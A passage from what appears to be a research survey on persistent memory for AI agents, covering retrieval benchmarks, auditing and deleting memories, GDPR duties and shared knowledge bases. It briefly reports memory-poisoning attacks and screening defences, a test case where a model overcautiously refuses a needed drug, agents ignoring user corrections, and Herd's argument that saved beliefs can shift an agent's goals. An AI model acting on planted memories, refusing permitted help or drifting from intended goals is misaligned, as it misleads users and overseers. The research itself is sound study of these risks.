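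The test put Graphiti at a disadvantage in one respect, because Graphiti expects short episodes and the researchers loaded each paper as a single one. They then had to leave out the original text to stay near the limit. The result therefore shows that the graph's extracted facts were a poor replacement for the papers, but not how a graph linked to short passages would perform.

On the full version of the second set, adding keyword search raised the plain embedding search's score from 8.72 to 9.22. Mem0 and the researchers' own system, Theoria, scored within 0.03 points of that when they also had keyword search. Preparing the plain search took about a minute and a half, while preparing Theoria took about ten hours.

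*Entity-Memory Graph Retrieval Improves Evidence Coverage in Long-Conversation Question Answering* (2026) kept the stored memories and the answering model fixed, and found that following a graph's links retrieved more of the relevant evidence. More evidence doesn't always produce better answers, because the model can still misuse it, so the paper measured answer quality separately.

The best format also depends on the question. In *On the Structural Memory of LLM Agents*, Zeng, Fang and colleagues (2024) stored the same documents as passages, triples, single-fact sentences, summaries, or all four together. When the program refined its query over repeated searches, GPT-4o-mini answered 77.0% of reading-comprehension questions correctly from passages and 60.5% from triples. On HotPotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, passages and triples had nearly equal F1 scores, 79.1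 and 78.8 respectively. Using all four formats raised the score to 82.1.

### Plain text and a search tool

If the original text matters so much, an agent might need only a log and a good way to search it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* with ReFind, a system that leaves chat logs unedited and lets the agent search them by keyword. The agent can limit a search by date, and it sees the messages around each match. It saves useful passages, tries new keywords for up to four rounds, then answers from what it saved.

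ReFind averaged 58.2% over six sets of questions. HippoRAG 2, the best of the graph systems, averaged 53.2%, and a single keyword search 48.8%. Searching repeatedly therefore seems to account for much of ReFind's advantage. All the systems used GPT-4o-mini, but Li and colleagues took the rival systems' scores from another paper.

Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, gave an agent a text log and grep, a standard tool that finds lines matching a pattern. The agent summarizes its context when the window fills up, but the log keeps every message and tool result. The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-9B for each kind of memory, rewarding correct answers:

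| Task | Summaries only | MemGPT-style memory | Summaries, log and grep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up exact values | 13.9% | 99.9% | 97.4% |
| Find and count entries in service logs | 6.6% | 50.0% | 95.3% |
| Research three questions in one session | 38.1% | 39.9% | 46.9% |
| Answer questions about an agent's past actions | 45.2% | 45.4% | 46.1% |

The second task is the closest to the billing agent's work. Grep can count matching lines without printing them, which probably helped. The log made little difference on the last task, where many questions were about causes and changes that a summary can preserve. On that task, the agent with grep used 2.3 times as many tokens as the one with only summaries. On the first two tasks, the grep agent used 29% as many tokens as the MemGPT-style agent.

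Grep's lead on the research task is less certain because it appeared only after training. Before training, the agent with only summaries scored 45.2% and the agent with grep scored 40.9%. Training raised the grep agent's score and lowered the other's. Yang and colleagues didn't test a graph, and they acknowledge that grep works poorly when the agent can't guess the right words.

Sen and colleagues at PwC compared grep with embedding search on 116 LongMemEval questions, using ten combinations of a model and an agent program. When the search results went straight into the model's context, grep scored higher in all ten, by 1.7 to 23.3 percentage points. The searchable files also contained dated events that a model had extracted in advance, so this wasn't purely a test of raw logs.

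The program around the search mattered about as much as the search method. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep answered 93.1% of questions correctly in the researchers' own program and 76.7% in Claude Code. Codex with GPT-5.4 fell from 93.1% to 55.2% when grep wrote its results to a file that the agent had to open.

### Why the results disagree

Mem0's F1 on LoCoMo was 6.2 in the tests by Zhou and colleagues and 34.6 in those by Wu and colleagues. Zep handled changed facts best in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but in the scores that Li and colleagues reused, it got 7% and 3% on two tests of finding the current version of a fact. A single keyword search got 48% and 3%.

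The answering model is one likely reason. In Wu and colleagues' tests, moving from the 9B to the 27B model raised MemoryOS's F1 on LongMemEval from 41.0 to 51.5, a bigger gain than most changes of memory system would give.

Settings can matter even more. MemOS can save memories in a fast mode or in a finer mode that processes them more heavily. Zhou and colleagues measured an F1 on LoCoMo of 40.8 with the fast mode and 5.0 with the finer one. Someone who tested only one mode could rank MemOS among the best systems or among the worst.

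Scoring rules and time limits also make the results harder to compare. Exact matching penalizes correct paraphrases, F1 penalizes long answers, and a model judge may be too generous or too strict. The two-day limit removed Zep from one LongMemEval ranking, although Zep had come first in another.

Some of the results also come from developers of memory products, who have an interest in the outcome. Mem0's reported gain of at least 20 points came from the company's own tests. *Memanto* (2026) presents a system without a graph and argues that graphs add little, citing Mem0's finding of a gain of about 2%. *EngramaBench* (2026) presents a graph system, reports an advantage for it on questions that connect different parts of a user's life, and withholds its scoring formulas "for confidentiality". Many academic papers have a milder form of this problem, because the researchers are testing their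 own methods.

### Beyond conversations

Good recall in a conversation may not help an agent complete a task. Wu and colleagues ran 11 memory systems on MemoryArena, and none completed any shopping or travel tasks. Zep had the highest average success rate, at 12.5%, but this depended on solving 45% of the physics problems. The physics scores are all multiples of 5%, so there were probably only about 20 problems. Without physics, Zep's average falls to 4.3%, below MemGPT's 5.9%.

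The model may have been too weak for the memory to matter. *Harness the Memory* (2026) used another small model, Qwen3-8B, and its agents scored between 2.6% and 4.0% on travel planning with every kind of memory, even with credit for partly satisfied requirements. Wu and colleagues' results also don't include an agent without memory, so we can't tell how much any of the systems helped.

A few benchmarks cover other kinds of work. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) compares a Mem0-style store, a graph with dates and a Markdown file as memory for an agent that looks up information in digital building models. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) tests procedural memory as well as memory of facts about the user.

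Neither of the two large comparisons includes a code library like Voyager's or a project file like AGENTS.md, so their results can't rank the four designs. A fairer test would give the same agent the same history in four forms: a log, a code library, a set of project notes and a knowledge base. With each form, the agent would have to say where the billing server is and then deploy the software there. A code library might do badly on the question and well on the deployment, and a benchmark with only questions would not measure its main advantage.

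## Auditing, correcting and deleting memories

An engineer who suspects that the billing agent has been working from bad information needs to do more than read its memory. A full audit has five operations:

1. List what the agent holds on a subject, such as the billing server.
2. Trace an entry to the event or document it came from.
3. Reconstruct what the agent held at an earlier time, such as the day of a failed deployment.
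4. Correct an entry.
5. Delete an entry, along with its copies and whatever the agent derived from it.

Suppose the April notice also gave the mobile number of Dana, the engineer in charge of the move, and Dana later asks the company to delete the number. The table shows what each operation would involve in the four designs.

| Operation | Log | Code library | Task-specific stores | Knowledge base |
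|---|---|---|---|---|
| List entries on the server | Search every line, under every name for the server | Read the scripts, which may give only a numerical address | Open every project's files | Open one page or node |
| Trace the location | The entry is the original record | See who changed the script and when | Often impossible unless the note cites a source | Follow the citation, if there is one |
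| Reconstruct 19 April | Read the log up to that date | Restore that day's version | Restore that day's version of every file | Filter by date, if the store keeps old versions |
| Correct the location | Add a new entry and leave the old one | Edit the script and test it | Edit every copy | Edit one entry, then check its dependents |
| Delete Dana's number | Rewrite a record meant never to change | Clean the scripts and their history | Find every copy, then clean the history | Remove the entry, its old versions and its source |

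Deleting information is hard in all four kinds of memory. The agent may have copied Dana's phone number into a troubleshooting tip ("text Dana if a deployment fails") and a summary of the April session. It may also have noted, after using the number, that Dana rarely answers on Fridays. A search for the number would miss that note because the note doesn't contain it.

Listing an agent's memories matters because people often don't know what it has saved. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 2,050 memory entries from real assistants, 96% of which the system had created without the user's authorization.

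Correcting a memory also doesn't undo what the agent has already done based on it. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat a request in slightly different words, which the outside service treats as a new request. A repeated payment request, for example, would make the company pay twice.

### When a fact held and when the agent learned it

Zep records when each fact was true (valid time) and when the store held it (transaction time, or recording time). Reconstructing an earlier state requires both kinds of date, and any database can keep them.

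Suppose payments fail on 19 April. The agent checks region A's status page, finds no problem and blames the billing software. On 2 May it reads that the engineers had moved the server two days early, on 18 April. A store with two clocks would then hold five versions of the location:

| Location | True from | True until | Recorded | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 12 March | | 12 March | 14 April |
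| Region A | 12 March | 20 April | 14 April | 2 May |
| Region B | 20 April | | 14 April | 2 May |
| Region A | 12 March | 18 April | 2 May | |
| Region B | 18 April | | 2 May | |

To find what the agent held at time $q$ about the world at time $w$, the program selects the versions that meet two conditions:

$$\text{true from} \le w < \text{true until} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{recorded} \le q < \text{replaced}$$

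An empty cell counts as a date in the distant future. With both $w$ and $q$ set to 19 April, only the second row qualifies, so the agent believed the server was in region A. With $w$ at 19 April and $q$ at 3 May, only the last row qualifies, and the answer is region B. The agent therefore followed its records on 19 April, but they were wrong.

If the store had simply changed the date of the move on 2 May, it would look as though the agent had ignored its own memory. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) argues more generally that with one clock, an auditor can't tell whether the world changed after a decision or someone later corrected the record. *post-graph-rag* (2026) considers the recording clock the auditable one for explaining a past decision, because that clock reconstructs "a past answer rather than a past world".

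Some systems keep this history for only part of their data. *Agent memory: patterns, tradeoffs, open problems* cites a user's report from January 2026 that Graphiti kept old versions of the links in its graph but could overwrite a node's attributes. If the server's location were stored as an attribute, the region A entry might be gone.

If memories are files kept in git, the version history shows when each change was committed, so an engineer can restore the billing notes as they stood on 19 April. Git doesn't record when a fact was true, so the notes have to include that date. Finding out what the agent read that day also requires a log of the files it opened.

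### Accuracy in HEAMS

Goel and colleagues designed HEAMS to test whether memory systems that recall well also give users control. They ran each system through the same interface, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent's model. Besides Mem0, Letta and HippoRAG 2, they tested two baselines and a prototype of their own:

- One baseline had no memory.
- The other, "recent history", put as much of the latest history as would fit into the context window, word for word.
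- The prototype, MilaMem, keeps a raw log and a searchable store of the original messages, and marks each stored message as current, superseded or removed.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. BEAM's questions are about conversations of 100,000 to 1 million tokens. Evo-Memory tests whether an agent can reuse what it has learned. The agent works through a series of mathematics problems, science questions and function-calling tasks, and is given the correct answer after each.

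| Memory | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | BEAM 100K | BEAM 500K | BEAM 1M | STALE | Evo-Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 6.8 | 13.8 | 13.9 | 15.6 | 10.6 | 80.4 |
| Recent history | 93.8 | 51.0 | 50.8 | 31.4 | 29.9 | 69.8 | 81.8 |
| Mem0 | 81.2 | 71.0 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 44.9 | 48.3 | 80.0 |
| Letta | 74.2 | 54.6 | 51.5 | 43.9 | 45.9 | 36.4 | 81.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 89.4 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 80.7 |
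| MilaMem | 81.6 | 73.2 | 59.8 | 52.6 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 80.9 |

Recent history did best on LoCoMo, where the whole conversation fits, and worst of the five memories on the two longest BEAM sets, where most of the conversation doesn't fit. HippoRAG 2 led at every BEAM length. In this setup it returned whole sessions in their original wording, so its lead is also consistent with the earlier evidence for keeping the original text.

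On Evo-Memory, no system beat the agent without memory by more than 1.33 points, and Mem0 did slightly worse than no memory. The tasks may offer little to reuse, since solving one competition problem rarely helps with the next. The agent without memory also got 90.8% of the function-calling tasks right, which left little room for improvement. Still, the result suggests that a system that remembers conversations won't necessarily learn from work.

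The memories used tokens and time at different stages. Recent history used between 98,000 and 238,000 tokens per question on the recall tests, while the other memories used at most about 12,000. But on LongMemEval, HippoRAG 2 took 1,533 seconds per question and Mem0 took 813, mostly to store the history, compared with less than three seconds for recent history.

These scores come from a single run of each system, and the small gaps could easily change with different settings. GPT-4o-mini judged most of the answers, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against people's. On LoCoMo it followed lenient rules, accepting any date within 14 days of the right one.

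### Asking the agent what it remembers

Goel and colleagues tested the first two audit operations by having users ask the agent what it had stored on a topic. The judge checked whether the agent reported the relevant memories completely, gave their sources and dates, distinguished current facts from old ones, and left out unrelated information. The next table gives the average scores and the results for deletions and edits.

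| Memory | Account of what it holds | Successful deletions | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent history | 84.0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Mem0 | 80.7% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Letta | 65.9% | 19% | 3.7% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 81.6% | 0% | 3.7% |
| MilaMem | 82.6% | 47% | 3.0% |

The averages include partial credit. The best system, recent history, met every requirement in only 58.4% of the 320 scenarios. The agent with no memory scored 35.2%, mainly because it correctly reported having no memories of a topic and had no unrelated memories to reveal.

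Agents were particularly weak at attributing facts to the right source details. They passed 56.7% of 67 checks with recent history, 32.8% with Mem0 and 1.5% with Letta. An engineer who asks the billing agent where it got "region B" may therefore get a poor answer even if the store has the source, so inspecting the store directly is safer.

### Why corrections and deletions failed

The test of edits and deletions used 100 histories from *MEME*. In the last session of each, the user changed one fact and asked the agent to forget another. An answer counted as a success only if the agent had known the old fact beforehand. Without this condition, the agent with no memory would have been credited with forgetting 94 of the 100 facts.

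The edit test used questions about facts that depended on the changed one, so the low scores don't necessarily mean the systems can't store a correction. For the billing server, this would be like correcting its location and then asking how long a request takes. An answer that mentioned the old value alongside the new one also counted as a failure. The scores therefore fit the near-zero results that *MEME* found for dependent facts.

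The deletion scores partly reflect how HEAMS connected to each system:

- Mem0 can delete a memory by its ID number, but the adapter that linked it to HEAMS didn't expose this function.
- HippoRAG 2 deletes a passage only when given its exact text, so an ordinary request to forget something has no effect.
- Letta's agent could edit the notes in its context window but couldn't delete archived passages or past conversations.
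- MilaMem had a model choose up to five matching entries to hide from future searches.

The zeros for Mem0 and HippoRAG 2 therefore measure what happens when a user asks in plain language and nobody has connected the request to the systems' own tools, not what a developer could do with those tools.

The test procedure also made deletion harder by querying the agent about the fact before the request and saving the question and answer in memory, which created another copy to find. Real agents can create copies the same way. If someone asks for Dana's number and the agent saves the exchange, the number is stored in two places.

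Even MilaMem's 47% measures only what the agent said, and the hidden entries stayed on disk in its raw log. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark with 50 sets of conversations and 1,742 questions, also found that deleted information remained retrievable. According to Goel and colleagues, no system in that benchmark fully succeeded on more than 1.5% of requests, because each either left the information recoverable or deleted far too much.

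Removing information from a model's weights isn't enough to make an agent forget it, because persistent memory can restore it. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) tested three methods of making Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B forget selected facts. Adding persistent memory improved answers about those facts in five of six retrained models.

### Rules on what to keep and reveal

If deletion is unreliable, an agent can avoid saving some information. Goel and colleagues tested rules such as "Do not retain the user's health information" with 96 facts in 12 categories. Each rule prohibited storing one category, and a model checked every fact before MilaMem could store it.

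Without this check, MilaMem saved everything. With it, at most 15.6% of prohibited facts could still be recalled, but recall of permitted facts fell from 100% to 84.5%. The model didn't fully follow any of the 12 rules, and it often blocked information merely because it looked sensitive. When the rule prohibited something else, the model still rejected 62 of 88 entries about government identity documents and half of the entries about health.

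Another rule controlled what the agent could see after a search. In 729 tasks, the agent wrote an email or chat message, and its memory contained some details that were appropriate for the recipient and some that weren't. A model checked each retrieved memory and withheld sensitive ones unless the task clearly needed them.

| Memory | Tasks with a leak | Helpful answers | Helpful and no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
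| None | 2.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Recent history | 69.0% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| Mem0 | 68.9% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Letta | 62.3% | 76.3% | 23.2% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 71.7% | 94.8% | 26.7% |
| MilaMem | 57.6% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with the rule | 31.8% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

The rule cut leaks by almost half and lowered helpfulness by about five points. Without it, none of the memory systems produced as many helpful, leak-free messages as the agent with no memory. The labels for what was appropriate came from an artificial dataset that the researchers didn't validate, so the exact rates may differ in real correspondence.

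Similar checks helped against false or malicious memories planted by an attacker. MilaMem resisted 40% of 360 attacks on its own and 88.6% when a model screened memories before storage and after retrieval. The researchers developed the screening rules using examples from the same benchmark, so the checks may work less well against new attacks.

### How much research covers auditing and deletion

Ding and colleagues coded 435 works, mostly on agents with persistent memory, by the operations each one addressed. A work could count toward several.

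| Operation | Works |
|---|---|
| Retrieving information | 269 |
| Writing it | 200 |
| Auditing its use | 88 |
| Forgetting it | 66 |
| Rolling back its effects | 27 |

None of the 435 works reported how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it required. Most of the searches deliberately targeted neglected subjects such as rollback and deletion, so the sample probably overstates the share of research on them. The share of works covering forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in the 2023 sample to 46% in the 2026 sample.

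The survey also includes a small experiment with nine simulated situations, including a restart, a withdrawn permission and a deletion request. A program written to follow the test's rules met all 15 requirements for actions such as recording a deletion or blocking an unauthorized task. Three plain-text stores each met seven. The model read everything in the first, only the latest entries in the second and the results of an embedding search in the third. Mem0 met three and returned a deleted billing address.

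All the stores used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the researchers don't present the experiment as a test of commercial products. But the identical scores for the three text stores suggest that better search wouldn't have helped. The model could infer from the stored text that a value had been deleted, but the stores had no fields recording which permissions were current, which entries conflicted or which actions had been rolled back.

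### Complete logs and the duty to erase

A log is useful for audits because nobody can change it unnoticed, but this also makes deletion difficult. The same problem affects any store that keeps its history. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), the delete command gives an entry an end date but never physically removes it. This suits the server's old location, which an engineer may need later, but not Dana's number. *LEDGER* (2026) keeps changed values available for questions about the past but excludes deleted values from answers about either the present or the past.

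European Union law can require organizations both to delete data and to keep it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people rights to see their personal data, correct errors and, in many circumstances, have the data erased. An organization can refuse erasure where another law requires it to keep the data. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to record events automatically. Their providers and users must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on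 AI has been published*, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

The billing agent probably isn't a high-risk system, but the GDPR still covers Dana's number. One way to reduce the conflict is to keep personal details in a separate store and put only a reference to them in the log. After a deletion, the log would still show that the agent read a notice on 14 April and used a contact number from it, but the reference would no longer lead to the number. Another way is to encrypt each person's details with a separate key and destroy the key on request. Both methods require the program to recognize personal data before it writes the log, and neither removes a copy that the agent has already put in a summary.

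Finding those copies depends on knowing what each was derived from. Ding and colleagues point out that a program can follow links from a deleted entry to everything derived from it, but only if earlier summaries preserved the links. A summary that drops its sources to save space makes auditing and erasure harder. ChatGPT has a simpler form of the problem, since users have to delete saved memories, chat history, files and connected apps separately.

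### Whether the agent used an entry

A clear, well-sourced entry doesn't prove that the agent acted on it. Suppose the agent deploys to region B, and its knowledge base has an entry placing the server there. The agent may have read that entry, or it may have queried the inventory without opening the knowledge base. A record of its searches would show whether the entry reached the context window. HEAMS keeps such a record, along with every message and tool call that the agent saw.

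An agent may ignore a correction even when it is in the context window. Ding and colleagues cite research in which agents retrieved a user's earlier correction and still violated it most of the time. They also describe the opposite problem, in which a retrieved memory influences the answer to a request that didn't call for it.

The most direct test is to repeat the task without the entry. An engineer could restore the agent's state from just before the deployment, remove "region B", and run the task again on a copy of the system. If the agent now chooses region A, the entry probably affected the original choice. A model can make different choices on identical inputs, so the engineer would need to run the task several times both with and without the entry.

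## The case for one knowledge base shared across tasks

The argument for sharing one rule-governed knowledge base across an agent's tasks has five premises:

1. Lessons from one task are often useful in others.
2. Separate stores duplicate facts, and the copies drift apart.
3. Rules can keep a common store consistent.
4. People can check explicit entries that cite their sources.
5. These benefits outweigh the cost of upkeep and the danger that one bad entry misleads every task.

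The premises come from different people, most of whom defend only one or two of them.

### Do lessons recur?

Mozilla.ai, a company set up by Mozilla, thinks agents waste a great deal of work by making the same mistakes in isolation. Its announcement *cq* describes a shared store that resembles Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers. For example, an agent might learn that the payments company Stripe returns the code 200, which normally means success, even when it rejects a request for exceeding a limit, and propose this as an entry. Other agents search the store before unfamiliar work, so they can handle the error in their first draft. They also confirm entries that work and flag stale ones.

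Wilson (2026), in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, the draft proposal for cq, claims that every agent rediscovers failures that thousands of others have already solved. Dolezal (2026), in *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory*, reports that in 107 coding sessions on one open-source project, 68 facts came up in work on more than one ticket, and that agents learned one build requirement in 59 sessions across 40 tickets.

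Dolezal was writing for Dosu, which sells shared memory for agents. The sessions also covered only one project, so a good AGENTS.md file might have held many of the same facts. The figures support sharing memory between tasks on one project more than sharing it between projects.

*Agent KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested a broader kind of sharing, in which agents use lessons from other datasets and other agent programs. A model turns logs of successful and failed attempts into experience records. Each record describes a type of problem and the general steps for solving it, and may add the goal, common mistakes, the subject area and the difficulty. The design also allows links between records, but the working system described in an earlier version of the paper omitted them for simplicity.

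The agent retrieves general workflows from similar problems during planning, then records that address specific mistakes during the feedback stage. A "disagreement gate" is meant to keep retrieved advice from disrupting the agent's own reasoning.

In one task, an agent had to measure the distance between the first two atoms in a protein file. Without the store, it used the wrong lines of the file and got 0.961 ångströms. With the store, it retrieved advice to use only lines of a certain type and to check the result against known bond lengths, and it got 1.456 ångströms.

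In the earlier version of the paper, the store raised the share of tasks that the agent program smolagents solved on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, from 68.5% to 73.9%, with three tries per task in both cases. The latest version reports a larger gain, from 55.2% to 73.9%, but it compares one try per task without the store to three tries with it. On the software issues in SWE-bench, the store raised the share solved by OpenHands, another agent program, from 24.3% to 28.3%, with one try per issue in both cases.

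The earlier version also tested parts of the system on GAIA's 165 tasks, using GPT-4.1:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No store | 55.2% |
| Agent KB without retrieval | 57.6% |
| Agent KB with raw logs in place of records | 58.2% |
| Full Agent KB | 61.2% |

Some of the gain probably came from letting the agent with Agent KB revise its first answer, rather than from the store itself. The difference between raw logs and structured records was only five tasks. Tang and colleagues also found that Agent KB corrected 25 of the original errors but introduced 15 new ones.

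These experiments compare a shared store with no store, not with the same records divided into separate stores, so they don't test whether combining the records helps. The records for GAIA came from four other sets of general questions, and those for SWE-bench came from three other programming datasets. The results therefore show that lessons can help with new tasks of a similar kind, but not that a lesson from programming helps with web research.

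### When accurate memories mislead

A sound lesson can do harm on a task where it doesn't apply. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrapBench*, built 1,050 test conversations of 18 to 40 turns to study this problem. Each ends with a question that a model could answer without the history, but the history tempts the model toward a bad answer. There are four kinds of trap, illustrated by these examples:

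- The model makes 24 from 6, 8, 6 and 8 using basic arithmetic. It then has to make 24 from 4, 1, 1 and 1, and misses the solution 4! × 1 × 1 × 1 because it keeps trying basic arithmetic.
- A production job requires answers in a strict XML format. The user then asks for a single number as a quick check, and the model replies with a full XML document.
- A user berates the model for recommending epinephrine to a child with a rare condition that makes the drug fatal. The model then refuses to recommend it for a healthy child who needs it.
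- The history contains a false premise, for example that a drug's "teratogenic effects" (its tendency to cause birth defects) are good for development. The model then calls such a drug reassuring.

The false premises account for 200 of the 1,050 cases. In the others, the memories were valid in their original context.

The researchers tested the full history and four memory frameworks. A model graded each answer for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency. The table gives the average scores, with and without the cases that contain false premises.

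| Memory | Gemini 3 Flash, all cases | Gemini, accurate memories | Qwen3-30B, all cases | Qwen, accurate memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 81.6% | 81.8% | 78.7% |
| Full history | 60.7% | 53.6% | 71.0% | 72.7% |
| LightMem | 70.1% | 70.4% | 70.1% | 70.4% |
| MemOS | 60.7% | 62.2% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
| SimpleMem | 54.7% | 53.6% | 62.9% | 64.8% |
| EverMemOS | 71.2% | 71.7% | 66.5% | 69.4% |

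All five scored worse than using no memory, even when the memories were accurate. But the researchers designed the cases to cause failures, so the scores don't measure how often memory misleads agents in ordinary use. On a subset of cases where the task changes, having a history did no harm by itself. The average score was 92.3% without memory, 94.4% with a history that contained no trap, and 31.1% with the trap.

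The test used single conversations, not a knowledge base shared across tasks, but something like the XML example could happen if one project's formatting rule went into a store that every project reads. An entry could state its scope ("production reports only"), although the model would still have to follow it. Wang and colleagues recovered part of the loss with a prompt warning about such traps, which raised the scores of three memory methods by 11 to 15 points with Gemini and by 2.5 to 4 points with Qwen.

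### Duplicate facts

Tang and colleagues complain that individual agent programs don't share useful experience, and *FedAgentKE* (2026) describes the same fragmentation. Because of this fragmentation, the billing agent's stores no longer matched after it corrected only one of them.

A shared knowledge base would remove those duplicates, but it would also duplicate the company's server inventory. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management*, the statement from the Olympia summit that Huawei supported in November 2026, discusses two ways to handle this. A company can copy data from its systems into a knowledge graph, which makes answers faster, but the company has to refresh the copy regularly. Or it can use a virtual graph, which leaves the data in place and queries the original systems. This picks up changes immediately, but it is more complex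 and depends on those systems to respond well.

Querying the inventory for the server's location seems better than keeping another copy in the knowledge base. The knowledge base could then hold information that no other system records, such as why the web shop times out after 50 milliseconds. But it would be much smaller than a store of all the agent's knowledge.

### Consistency and checking

The participants in the Olympia summit put most of their hopes in ontologies. An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain, the relations between them, and the rules they follow. The Olympia statement proposes that an agent accept an update $\Delta$ to its memory,

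$$M_{t+1} = M_t \oplus \Delta,$$

only if the resulting facts $S_{t+1}$ are consistent with the ontology $O$. If the ontology allows a server only one location at a time, the program would reject "region B from 20 April" until the agent gave the region A entry an end date.

The participants don't think this is enough to make a memory reliable, since a false location can fit every rule. They doubt that all the layers of an agent's memory can be made fully consistent, partly because what counts as a conflict can depend on context. They recommend knowledge graphs as one layer in a mixed system, "not as a complete memory solution".

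Some evidence suggests that how a system manages its lessons matters as much as the lessons themselves. In experiments on financial forecasting, *Closing the Feedback Loop* found that the same accumulated experience could harm performance or greatly improve it, depending on how the system managed its use.

The summit's panel also argued that people can't explain what a model remembers in its weights, but can query and inspect explicit statements. *A skill for single-player agentic knowledge management* (Abrahms, 2026) describes a small store of such statements. Each fact has a topic, a scope, a source, a level of confidence, and the dates when an agent learned it and last verified it. Agents propose facts as they work, and Abrahms reviews them in a queue. A new session starts with only a list of topics, and the agent fetched the details of a fact in 61% of about 1,500 recent sessions. This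 shows that agents use the store, but not whether it improves their work.

The other extreme would be an encyclopedia like Wikipedia that AI agents write and maintain. A powerful model could answer a question once for everybody, which would be cheaper than having many people ask weaker models the same question in separate chats. People could also watch the edits for signs of trouble, such as a burst of activity on a page about a dangerous technology. But agents might waste a lot of money on edit wars, and other models would have to keep them from publishing dangerous material.

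Citations help only if someone checks them. Dolezal examined pages in Dosu's store and found that some gave incorrect file paths and one cited a source that didn't support its claim. Users who find a mistake may not be able to fix it, because current systems handle requests to correct or delete entries poorly.

### One format for every task

A single memory format would probably make some tasks harder. A deployment script, the exact wording of a notice and a server's location have little in common, and no memory system did best on every task in side-by-side tests.

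Supporters of a shared knowledge base can reply that it doesn't have to contain everything in one format. The billing server's page could link to the script in a code library and to the April notice in a log. The page would record the current location, its dates and what depends on it. The panel at the Olympia summit similarly concluded that the right combination of graphs, embedding search and ordinary databases depends on the use.

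This is a good reply, but it weakens the original proposal. The agent would still need several stores, and it would use the knowledge base to find out which information is current.

### Upkeep and the example of Cyc

The Olympia statement suggests keeping an item $x$ only if

$$\text{value}(x) - \text{cost}(x) > \theta,$$

where $\theta$ is a chosen threshold. The trouble is that the agent pays the cost now and learns the value later.

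Cyc is the best-known example of how hard it is to maintain a large knowledge base. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to give computers common sense, and specialists spent decades writing millions of facts and rules by hand in a formal language. Cyc never became the general foundation for AI that Lenat had hoped for. The team also gave up on making the whole knowledge base consistent and divided it into "microtheories", which had to be internally consistent but could contradict each other. For example, vampires could exist in a microtheory about fiction but not in one about biology.

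Language models have greatly reduced the work of writing records. Tang and colleagues compared automatically generated records with records written by three computer science students. On GAIA, the scores were 75.2% with the generated records and 77.0% with the students' records. The gap was larger on SWE-bench, where the scores were 51.0% and 55.7%. Karpathy's case for wikis also relies on this reduction in work.

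But besides writing statements, people working on Cyc had to decide how they fitted together and which ones applied in a given context. Models can help with these decisions too, but they make mistakes and can be expensive, as the cost of SOMEM's wiki showed. Abrahms can review one person's queue of facts, but a company with thousands of agents would need many reviewers or would have to leave most entries unchecked. The Olympia participants note that companies rarely have the arrangements that standards bodies use to maintain a shared vocabulary. They support adoption only if the gain in quality exceeds the cost of building and maintaining the system, and they don't claim that it always will.

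### One mistake, many readers

Projects that share a store are more likely to all be right or all be wrong about a fact. Suppose four projects need the billing server's location, and each entry has a 90% chance of being correct. With four separate entries whose errors are independent, all four projects have the right location about 66% of the time and all four have the wrong one 0.01% of the time. With one shared entry, all four have the right location 90% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time.

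The average number of projects that get wrong information is 0.4 in both cases. A shared entry is better if the projects have to agree, as the web shop and the billing software do, while separate entries are better if the company can tolerate one failure but not four at once. Another advantage of sharing is that an agent working on any of the four projects may notice the error, and one correction fixes it for all of them.

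Agents won't necessarily notice, however. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) compared helpful memories with conflicting ones, which recommended the opposite approach. Agents adopted the conflicting advice 25 to 41 percentage points more often. One reason is that the helpful advice often matched what the agent would have done anyway, while the conflicting advice was always something new.

An attacker could also plant a false entry to reach every reader at once, so a shared store needs stricter controls on writing than a private one.

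Mozilla.ai's system addresses these risks with human review and confidence scores. An agent first stores a lesson locally, and a person has to approve it before it reaches the team's store. Each entry's confidence score starts at 0.5, rises by 0.1 with each confirmation and falls by 0.15 with each flag. The score works well for stable facts, such as Stripe's error codes, but is slower to reflect a change. If four agents had confirmed the server's location in March, its score would be 0.9, and it would take three flags after the move to bring it below 0.5. Confirmations are also weak evidence if the agents all relied on the same entry.

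### Memory and alignment

A shared store could also spread beliefs that change what agents try to do. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) argues that an agent with lasting memory can end up with different effective goals, even if its model never changes. An agent's alignment is how well its goals and behavior match what people intend. Herd's argument has three steps:

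1. Agents that learn on the job will be more useful, so developers will give them lasting memory.
2. New beliefs affect how an agent interprets its goals. For example, an agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude, and save to memory, that some AI systems count as people. It would then apply the same values very differently.
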